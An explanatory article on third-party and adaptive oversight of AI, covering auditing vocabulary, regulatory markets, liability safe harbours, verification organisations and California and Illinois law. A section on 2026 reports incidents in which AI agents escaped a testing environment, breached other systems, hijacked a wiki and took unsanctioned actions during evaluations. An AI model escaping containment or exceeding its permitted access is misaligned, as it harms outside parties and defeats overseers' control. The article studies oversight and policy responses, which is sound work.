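# Third-party oversight of AI that adapts as the technology changes

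## What third-party, adaptive oversight means

In third-party oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), organisations other than the developer and the state check how companies design, sell and use AI systems. The oversight is adaptive when the people who write the rules and tests commit in advance to revising them as evidence and technology change. Outside checks are common in older industries, where accounting firms examine company books and private laboratories test electrical goods. In AI, most arrangements are recent and many are still proposals. Their designers disagree about who should pick the checkers, who should pay them and what should happen when they find a fault.

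The vocabulary is also unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by a US non-profit, uses "third-party assessment" for related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models or systems. These verbs have different meanings, and anyone who mistakes a test result for a certificate will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

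### Who checks, and what a check produces

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The company rents a general-purpose language model from a large developer and adds its own instructions and scoring rules. A hospital buys the tool to shortlist nurses.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certification from two international standards organisations, classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check is performed by the provider, as when the vendor's engineers test whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. It is still first-party if a consultant performs it on the vendor's behalf and under its control. A second-party check is performed by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as the hospital when it tries the tool before buying it. ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups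 and consumer-protection regulators in this category because they represent users. A third-party check is performed by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product, such as an outside laboratory that neither makes nor uses hiring software.

That definition allows the vendor to choose and pay the laboratory. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and separately define impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory can be free of the vendor's control and still favour the vendor in the hope of another contract. The example also involves two providers, the vendor and the developer of the underlying model, and a laboratory with no ties to one may do consulting work for the other.

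Evaluation means testing what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does in use. The laboratory might submit thousands of paired applications that differ only in the applicant's name and measure how far the rankings diverge. This measures the gap but doesn't establish whether it is acceptable. An audit compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion, and ISO/IEC requires the criteria to exist before the audit begins. So if nobody has settled how large a gap is acceptable, the laboratory can evaluate the tool for bias but cannot audit it. An auditor may also examine the vendor's practices, such as whether it logs complaints and acts on them.

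Certification is a written statement by a third party that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. When a vendor makes such a statement about its own tool, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration". Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition that a checker (a laboratory, auditor or certifier) is competent and impartial.

This oversight depends on evaluation, which is its least mature part. The Center for Democracy and Technology cautions that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. A bias certificate for the hiring tool is no more reliable than the paired-application test behind it, however many accredited bodies have signed it.

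### Five jobs, several bodies

This kind of oversight needs someone to set goals, write standards, qualify the checkers, do the checking and compel a remedy. For the hiring tool, the goal might be that equally qualified applicants get equal treatment whatever their sex or race. A standard turns that goal into instructions a laboratory can follow, specifying which groups to compare, how many applications to use and how large a gap counts as failure. Checkers can be qualified through accreditation or an official act. For example, an EU member state can authorise a "notified body" to check products before sale, or a government can license or designate a private body as an "independent verification organisation" to assess AI systems.

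If the tool then fails its check, somebody must be able to make the vendor repair it or stop selling it. A certifier cannot do that alone. It can suspend or withdraw its certificate, but the vendor may keep selling the tool unless the law or customers require a certificate.

One body seldom does all five jobs, because they require different kinds of authority and knowledge. Legislatures normally set the goals, since this means weighing the interests of applicants, employers and vendors against each other, but few legislatures could specify a bias test. Private laboratories can run one but can't fine anyone. Separating the jobs also avoids a conflict of interest, because a body that approved a product has a reason not to find later that the approval was a mistake.

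*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes how US aviation ran into that conflict in the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft as airworthy, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Until 1975 the Board was part of the Department of Transportation. After cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight, critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the Board's recommendations, and Congress made the Board independent. FAA staff still join some investigations, but they take no part in deciding the probable cause.

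The Board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them, by the count McCray and colleagues cite. Separating investigation from enforcement works there because the findings go to authorities with the power to act on them. AI evaluators often have no such authority to report to. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI. Of these bodies, only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

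### Rules that expect to change

A certificate for the hiring tool can become outdated in two ways. The developer may replace the underlying model, in which case the tool is no longer the version the laboratory tested and needs a new check under the existing standard. Or researchers may learn that the test missed something, for example that the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which comparing names would not reveal. In that case, the standard itself may need to change.

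Evidence from other fields on revising standards is discouraging. McCray and colleagues use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to re-evaluating an existing policy from scratch and systematically gather new facts to do so. They collected 32 US federal initiatives for revisiting existing rules and kept five. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that agencies had carried them out or had changed anything of substance. Some agencies had changed rules without studying the effects. The highway safety agency had produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust the rules.

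Air pollution standards are the most complete of the five surviving cases. Congress required a fresh scientific review of each standard every five years. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency compile the evidence, and a committee of outside scientists vets it before policy officials consider a new limit. For airborne particles, the reviews changed what the agency measured as well as the limit. The early standard covered all suspended particles, including visible smoke. Later standards covered particles under 10 micrometres and then those under 2.5, as studies tied the smaller particles to the worst health effects. AI testing is likely to need similar changes in what it measures. Yet the agency missed the five-year schedule, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders.

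Reassessment can follow a calendar or a reassessment trigger, which is an event that requires a new check. Triggers suit products that change without warning. Aviation depends on them: the Safety Board keeps investigators ready to start work when an accident happens. For AI, the obvious triggers are a model update, a new use and a harmful incident. Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI, which Schwab and colleagues describe, already requires suppliers' systems to pass verification again after a major model update, though it binds only suppliers that sell to the government.

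Obligations can also arrive in stages. The vendor might run a pilot at a single hospital under light checks, then face a full audit before selling more widely. Drug regulation works somewhat like this, with clinical trials before approval and surveillance afterwards, when far more people, and more varied groups, take the drug. McCray and colleagues judge the older American surveillance programme weak because busy doctors had little reason to suspect and report bad reactions to treatments they had chosen. Any scheme that relies on employers to report faults in their own hiring software would have the same problem.

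Expiry dates change what happens when nobody acts. A certificate without an end date stays in force even if nobody reviews it. If it lapses after a year, the vendor has to seek a new check. An expiry clause in a law puts the same pressure on legislators.

Regulators have good reasons to dislike adaptive rules. A rule that may soon soften is awkward to enforce, frequent revision can look like weakness under political pressure, and agencies short of money see re-examining old rules as a luxury. McCray and colleagues speculate that regulated firms, too, would often rather have a poor rule than a changing one. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, a report on a 2016 conference, covers both how law can keep up with technology and how regulated parties can cope with flexible rules. But adaptive rules also improve the incentives for research. If everyone regards a decision as permanent, nobody has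 much reason to pay for research that might overturn it, whereas a scheduled review creates demand for evidence. McCray and colleagues suggest using planned adaptation selectively, where the facts are very uncertain or the stakes very large. General-purpose AI seems to meet both tests.

### Coverage from design to use

Revising a rule does little good if the rule covers the wrong moment. A check at the point of sale would miss choices that the model's developer made a year earlier, and it would miss the hospital's decision, a year later, to use the nurse-ranking tool on applicants for management posts. Oversight is systemic, in the sense relevant here, when it follows a system from design through sale to use. (The "systemic risk" of EU law is a different idea, a category of danger attached to the most capable models.)

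The term comes from health research. Vayena and Blasimme (2018), in *Health Research with Big Data*, start from the fact that researchers now reuse health data for years, combine them with data from phones and shops, and pass them between organisations. A consent form that a patient signs at the outset cannot foresee those uses, and neither can an ethics committee that reviews a study once. They propose "systemic oversight", which no single body carries out and which is not confined to one phase of the data's life. It has six features:

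- Adaptivity means devising new safeguards for new kinds of data.
- Flexibility means treating data according to their actual use, whatever their source.
- Monitoring continues after the initial approval.
- Responsiveness means acting on emerging risks before they cause harm, and containing the harm if they do.
- Reflexivity means examining the assumptions behind the ways in which researchers classify people.
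- Inclusiveness means involving the people affected early, including groups that usually have little say.

Most of this applies easily to the hiring tool. Flexibility would bring the hospital's new use under review even though the software had not changed, and inclusiveness would give job applicants a say in what counts as a fair ranking.

The framework's weak point is accountability. When the developer, the vendor, the hospital and several checkers share responsibility, each can blame another. Vayena and Blasimme acknowledge this danger and answer that the people concerned should be able to modify the oversight process. That helps with legitimacy but does not settle who must fix the tool. They also leave procedures aside, and in *Systemic Oversight*, a shorter summary, they write that the principles need not become binding norms. A designer can use the framework to decide what oversight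 should cover, but not who should have the power to act.

### Why the idea gained ground in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) CTech, a technology news site, reported that lawmakers and researchers called for tighter oversight. OpenAI later published a technical report on the episode. According to Fortune (2026), the company found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and computation to use on a task that might have been impossible. OpenAI was evaluating the models internally without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The model that led the effort was an internal research prototype, so rules that applied only once a product went on sale would not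 have covered it.

In September, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident from earlier in the year, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and had confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. In a reply reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI wrote that it had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) that it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

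Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October, it disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

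The OpenAI cases show how much public knowledge depended on reporters and on what one developer noticed and chose to publish. They do not prove that an outside checker would have prevented anything. A checker who saw only the company's own incident log would have missed whatever the company missed. Outside testing also carries risks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

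Written rules on AI mostly rely on self-assessment. Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions (including the EU) with influence over AI policy but no frontier developer. They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Ninety record self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party, with some overlap where an instrument offers a choice. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, place a duty to evaluate on the company that built the model. Most provisions that call for safety testing set no threshold for failing. Where independent checking appears, it tends to come from financial supervision or data protection, which had auditors and certifiers before general-purpose AI existed.

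The study is a working paper that analyzes texts and does not measure whether anyone complies with them. Its sample is not random, and it leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Its counts also mix rules for developers with rules for the businesses that deploy their models. Even so, ninety to thirty is a wide gap, and the difference in practice is larger still if firms that have a choice usually take the cheaper option.

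A proposal to close that gap can be as light as a voluntary certificate or as heavy as a licence to operate. Five questions bring out the differences:

- Who sets the requirements: a legislature, a standards committee, the checker or the developer?
- Who qualifies the checker, who chooses it for a particular job, and who pays?
- What may the checker see, from a public version of the product to internal prototypes and logs, and what may it publish without the developer's consent?
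- Which events or dates require a new check?
- After a bad finding, who can make the developer or vendor do something about it, and how quickly?

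## Regulatory markets: licensed private regulators with publicly set goals

In a regulatory market, a government sets goals for an industry, licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy oversight from one of them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, proposed such markets for the wider economy before she and Jack Clark applied the idea to AI in December 2019. Clark was then at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, a company he co-founded and that the scheme would regulate. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) set out the original version. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) expanded it, and a law journal published the longer version in 2026.

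Regulatory markets are meant to correct two faults. Governments cannot turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough, which Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. When governments leave that job to industry standards committees, engineers make choices that belong to the public, which is a democratic deficit. For example, an ISO/IEC report on bias in AI offers statistical measures of discrimination, whereas courts and specialised regulators judge discrimination by legal argument and precedent.

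### From public goal to private regulator

The government first sets an outcome, stated as a number or a general principle. For hiring software, it might prohibit tools that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Companies and non-profits then apply for licences to regulate hiring software, and each must show that its methods achieve the outcome. One applicant might inspect training data, while another runs paired applications through the finished product. The government licenses several of them. The vendor of the nurse-ranking tool must sign a contract with one and pay its fee, but can choose which one and switch later.

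A private regulator would have more power than an auditor. It would write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and collect fines, and in Clark and Hadfield's version it could also revoke a company's licence to operate. It might also build software that continuously samples the vendor's rankings. Clark and Hadfield expect companies to share more data with a private regulator than with a government, because contracts and intellectual property law would limit how the regulator could use it.

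The government audits the results each regulator achieves among its clients. It can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to the licence of a regulator that misses the target. Because every regulator has to meet the same target, they compete on cost and efficiency and are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public.

Regulatory markets depend on the government being able to measure outcomes. Self-driving cars suit the scheme well, since an agency can count the crashes among each regulator's clients and see which regulator is doing worse. Measurement is harder in Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example, where the goal is to stop frontier models from helping people build biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needs a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose testers attack a model to find out whether they can make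 it do harm. An expert group would license companies whose testing "warrants high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to increase their capabilities. The group would decide what counts as high confidence, revise that standard as testing improved, and perhaps add numerical measures later.

Hadfield and Clark describe this as oversight of outcomes, but the experts would be judging methods, because nobody can count the biological attacks that a red team prevented. Governments already find it hard to judge technical methods.

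### Why competition might outpace legislation

When a legislature sets only the goal, licensed regulators can change their testing methods without a new law. For example, if a regulator learns that its name-swapping test misses bias against applicants with gaps in their employment, it can add a second test.

The larger argument for regulatory markets is that they could attract more money and staff. Clark and Hadfield note that the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total in 2017, while Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Industry standards bodies also draw on private resources, but they depend on volunteers from member companies, work by voting and consensus, and face little pressure to improve a standard once it has won. In a regulatory market, a safety team could leave an AI company, raise capital and sell its tools to the whole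 industry. Investors could back several approaches at once, and regulators with clumsy or expensive methods would lose clients. Clark and Hadfield doubt that engineers on government salaries would have comparable incentives to invent.

The market could also cross borders. In one hypothetical example, seven regulators oversee facial recognition companies. Three audit training data, three run statistical tests on the systems in use, and one convenes jury-like panels to judge test cases. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the audits of training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries without the governments agreeing on a common standard, though it may have to meet different demographic targets in each.

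Competition on cost rewards a regulator for finding a cheaper way to reach the existing target, but much less for discovering a harm that the target leaves out. A test for employment gaps costs clients money, and if the government's goal doesn't cover such gaps, the test doesn't help the regulator keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark are more hopeful, arguing that the chance to sell a solution gives entrepreneurs a reason to notice problems that companies and officials would rather ignore. That seems right where somebody is willing to pay for the solution. Otherwise, the methods may change quickly while the goals stay the same until politicians change them.

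### The search for a lenient regulator

A company that chooses and pays its own regulator has a reason to pick a lenient one. Weil (2026), a law professor, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that competition among regulators would make oversight laxer, as it did when issuers of securities shopped among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

Hadfield and Clark anticipated that private regulators might relax their standards to win clients. Their main safeguard is the licence, because a regulator that loses it loses its whole business. They add that rival regulators would have an interest in exposing any that cheat, and that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. They also warn against underfunding government oversight, citing federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes, and concede that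 governments would still have to recruit technical experts.

Weil replies that if a public body could second-guess the private regulators and withstand pressure from powerful firms, there would be much less reason to have private regulators. This reply is weak for self-driving cars, because counting crashes takes far less skill than working out how to prevent them, but strong for biological weapons, because the government has nothing to count.

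The small number of frontier developers makes this problem worse. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition among regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a given type of AI, since each regulator needs several clients. A regulator with two clients could hardly risk offending either, and if the government revoked that regulator's licence, there might be no other regulator ready to take over.

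Part of the difficulty is that governments know little about the models themselves. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry to accompany regulatory markets. Developers would confidentially disclose the size of their most advanced models, the training data, the tests they had run and any known risks. They would not have to pass any test. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so officials could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. The registry would also give officials some information they could compare with a private regulator's report, although it would still come from the developer.

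### How to pay a regulator: a game model

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used evolutionary game theory to study what kind of payment would keep private regulators alert. In such models, players try strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

The game has fifty regulators and fifty AI companies, and a government outside the game sets the payments. Companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. Each regulator chooses to be thorough or lax. In the main example, a thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. A company caught being unsafe has to slow down. Companies see whether their regulator is thorough or lax before they act, and they follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a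 thorough regulator.

Regulatory markets matter most in what Bova and colleagues call the "dilemma zone", where companies left to themselves would cut corners, although they would do better as a group if all were careful.

The government can pay regulators in two ways. With a bounty, it pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. With a "vigilant incentive", it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. The table shows a regulator's net payoff, calculated from the paper's formulas for its main example, in which being thorough costs 1 and the government payment is 1.2.

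| Companies' strategy | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant incentive, thorough regulator | Vigilant incentive, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. A thorough regulator deters its clients from breaking the rules, so it finds no violations, earns no bounty and loses the 1 it spent, while a lax regulator spends nothing and so loses nothing. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because although a bounty above about 1.67 would make thoroughness profitable if companies were always reckless, the income would disappear once they learned to comply under a thorough regulator. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing and companies in the dilemma zone stayed unsafe. Bova and colleagues also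 worry that regulators who depend on bounties have a reason to exaggerate or invent violations.

The vigilant incentive reverses the result in the bottom row. The thorough regulator keeps its 1.2 and ends up 0.2 ahead, while the lax one must return the money. The government pays for deterrence, whether or not there is anything to catch. If lax regulators detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough.

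The top row shows a weakness of regulatory markets. If companies are safe regardless, a lax regulator earns more than a thorough one, so regulators in the simulations sometimes became complacent and unsafe behaviour returned. A government regulator with the same detection rate deterred more because it never relaxed, but it also slowed companies down where the risk was so low that society would prefer speed. The market avoided most of that slowdown because private regulators gave up where their efforts could not change what companies did. Which system is better therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Bova and colleagues included large harms to outsiders, over-regulation was no longer an important concern.

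A calculation with invented numbers shows what the vigilant incentive requires of the government. Suppose a regulator receives a fee of 10 and vigilance costs 3. If the regulator is lax, its client breaks the rules, and there is a 0.5 chance that somebody later exposes the missed violation and the government reclaims the fee. The vigilant regulator nets 10 − 3 = 7, while the lax one expects 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the chance of exposure falls below 0.3, laxity becomes more profitable, because the expected loss of the fee is then less than the cost of vigilance.

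Bova and colleagues leave that chance out of their model and assume that the government discovers every miss. This is generous, since Hadfield and Clark describe governments as struggling to keep up with the technology. The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose, and it leaves out collusion, so it doesn't answer Weil's objection. In the toy calculation, laxity would become profitable again if a reputation for leniency brought in extra business worth more than 2. Bova and colleagues also don't settle who would fund the payments, which in the model come from the government on top of anything that clients pay.

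### Legal protection for certified developers

Hadfield and Clark would make oversight compulsory. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who names their work as one of his largest inspirations, proposes a voluntary system designed to attract developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its developers once a year.

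Developers that joined would receive a safe harbour from tort liability, so people could not sue them for damages when somebody else misused a model and caused harm. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would also remain liable for harm from their own use of their models. Ball's example is a model escaping from an internal deployment. The safe harbour would probably not have shielded OpenAI from a lawsuit over its agents' breach of Hugging Face.

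Ball's case for the bargain starts with US law on basic infrastructure, under which victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company. Ball thinks general-purpose AI will become the same kind of infrastructure. Without a safe harbour, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards of care, one accident at a time. Lawyers would pursue the developer with the most money, even if a smaller company had built the faulty product on its model. Ball adds that only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches victims.

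Ball also wants the certificate to cover the company rather than a particular model. Developers adjust their models almost weekly, and a rule that defines a model by its size or training method can soon miss the most capable systems. Oversight of the whole company would also cover models it uses only internally, such as the research prototype in the OpenAI case.

Ball's proposal gives up some of the public control that Hadfield and Clark wanted. They would have the government set the outcomes, whereas Ball would have the private bodies write the standards. The commission would mainly check whether an applicant is technically capable and independent of industry. It would have no broad power to make rules, though lawmakers could set specific targets once they had data on real harms. This arrangement is quicker to set up, but it leaves the private bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

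Ball proposes a collective penalty to deter lenient certification. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body certified immediately loses its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency, because another client's accident could lead to the loss of its own protection. Ball calls this penalty a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. But the commission might well hesitate to punish a bad certifier if most of the leading developers were its clients, because revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits.

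Weil objects to shielding certified developers from liability because the shield removes their reason to do more than certification requires. A developer that is liable for harm has a reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost, including ways that no certifier has thought of. Losing that incentive matters especially for AI because much of the danger falls on outsiders. Buyers of a toaster want it to be safe for their own sake, but a company that rents an AI agent may care much less about the strangers whose computers the agent could attack. Under the safe harbour, those strangers could sue only whoever misused the model, who may be untraceable or bankrupt.

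An article in The Dispatch, a US magazine, also raises a political objection. It argues that private governance works only if liability law remains a plausible threat. Developers will accept certification only if the alternative is unpleasant enough, so reforming the law for everyone else becomes counterproductive. The article also warns that legislators who hand the work to private bodies may stop following the technology. Ball offers a weaker form of protection, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could try to prove otherwise. Ball also suggests limiting the full safe harbour to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Either change would give victims more recourse than the full safe harbour, but might deter some developers from joining.

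Weil would also rely on private assessors, but would give the role to insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that misjudged a developer would pay the claims. Insurers would reassess a developer for each major new training run and each decision to release a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). They would have a direct financial stake in being right, which Ball's certifiers have only through their licences. This works less well for catastrophes. Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover losses on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that an insurer has no more at stake in such an event than a paid auditor. For those risks he wants public oversight, public backstops and liability shared by all frontier developers.

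### Fathom's independent verification organisations

Fathom, a US non-profit where Ball has held a fellowship, combined the two proposals into a model for legislation. It took government-set outcomes and competition among licensed checkers from Hadfield, and the voluntary certificate with legal benefits from Ball. Fathom calls the checkers independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Ball helped devise the idea, and quoted Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, as saying that certification would reduce risk below the industry standard but not eliminate it.

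An IVO has a different job from Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, which supervises a company and can fine it. The IVO develops technical criteria for meeting the government's goals, tests AI systems against them and grants or withdraws its verification. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in June 2026, Fathom insists that an IVO must examine the models with its own tools, not simply confirm that developers do what they say they do. Fathom has rehearsed the process with Transluce, a group that evaluates AI. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes how participants spent a day acting out the verification of two risks, that a model might write insecure computer code and that it might encourage self-harm.

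Fathom first presented the scheme as entirely voluntary, but by June 2026 it wanted verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. It would keep participation voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, where it expects companies to join for the legal benefits, access to insurance and an advantage over competitors. The OpenAI breach and similar incidents at other developers strengthened the case for compulsory verification. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in August that no independent institution would have discovered these failures if the companies had kept quiet, and a developer with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme. California enacted a voluntary version in September 2026, according to CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026).

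Fathom also concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one, and it leaves open whether there should be several IVOs or only one. Having a single IVO would prevent AI developers from choosing the most lenient one, but it would also remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark were relying on to make oversight keep pace with AI, and would do so for the risks where falling behind is most dangerous.

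## California and Illinois: a voluntary designation and a mandatory audit

In September 2026, California adopted a voluntary scheme under which the state will decide which auditors to officially recognize, but developers don't have to hire them. Illinois had adopted a law in July that requires its largest AI developers to pay for an independent audit every year, but no official decides who is qualified to perform it. An audit system needs both official recognition of auditors and mandatory audits, and each state has adopted only one of them. Illinois modeled its law on SB 53, a 2025 California law that doesn't require audits.

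### SB 53: published plans without an auditor

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, as the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains. They must publish a frontier AI framework, their own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report disclosing their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that.

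California legislators had earlier passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, Newsom objected to a blanket restriction on every application of frontier AI, then convened researchers and policy experts to advise on a replacement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two bills. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. Fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30% for a repeat violation, so a model that took $200 million of computing to train could have brought a first fine of up to $20 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

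In one draft of SB 53, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer followed its own safety protocol, and the Attorney General would have received the results, according to the California Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813. Legislators removed the audit before the bill became law.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without strong third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. The group quotes the expert report that Newsom commissioned, which held that "transparency alone is insufficient". If a developer reports that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found nothing alarming, officials cannot tell from its report whether the testers had two months or two days, or whether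 they tested the version that went on sale.

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (November 2026) defend SB 53 as a first step. They argue that governments that act early may entrench bad policy, while governments that wait leave people exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but must disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. Singer and colleagues expect California's early decisions, including how detailed it wants the frameworks to be and how officials sort incident reports, to shape its practice for years. They also want the state to strengthen its supply of evaluators and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

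Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined companies that SB 53 regulates. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on its advisory group, now works at OpenAI. They moved after their work on the report, so the moves are weak evidence of bias. But the moves suggest that few people understand frontier AI policy well and that developers can readily hire them. An audit profession would have to recruit from much the same group.

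### SB 813: a title for auditors

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which makes "independent verification organisation" (IVO) an official title for auditors. The enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to earn that title. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must then consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest.

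An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, at market rates and provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. A draft from the summer of 2026 had defined an IVO as a body without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. Read strictly, that would have stopped an IVO from relying on its clients' fees, and someone else would have had to pay. The final text bans operational and management dependence but requires only that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgment.

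The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has to consider failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. California has no automatic penalty for a missed fault, unlike the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues modelled. An IVO that overlooks a dangerous fault might lose its designation for incompetence, but only if the agency finds out and decides that the mistake shows incompetence.

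The law is loosely adaptive. It requires the agency to "regularly review" its criteria and revise them as technology, state law and industry standards change. An earlier version called for a review at least once a year. The Assembly committee changed this to "regularly" so that reviewers would not spend all their time on reviews as the number of standards grew. That concern was reasonable, but reviews of air pollution standards ran late even with a statutory deadline, and California's agency has no deadline. Designations also have no expiry date, although the first draft limited them to three years.

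SB 813 contains much less about what happens after an auditor becomes an IVO. It gives the IVO no right to see a model or a developer's test records. It does not require a new assessment after a model update or any other event, and a system that fails an assessment can stay on the market. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than twelve months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods, governance and funding, but need not include findings about AI systems.

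California also does not specify how safe AI must be, although setting the outcome was the one job that Hadfield and Clark reserved for government. Until the summer of 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, one for compliance with state law and a higher one for developers that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that the bill did not make clear whether the standards would be advice or something closer to regulation. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency will identify existing standards and consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

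### How the legal shield shrank

The first draft of SB 813 offered certified developers protection from lawsuits, similar to Ball's bargain. For example, a small firm might sue the developer of a certified AI agent that deleted the firm's customer records.

As it stood in March 2025, the bill would have made certification an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant win even if the claim is otherwise sound. A developer that showed the court its certificate would normally have won, though Pillsbury, a law firm, noted an exception for intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis described the effect as "civil immunity".

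By May 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, the defence had become a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Ball had also suggested this weaker protection. The presumption would still have helped the developer, because evidence of carelessness is usually in the developer's own files, but it wouldn't have ended the case. The January 2026 version dropped the presumption without replacing it.

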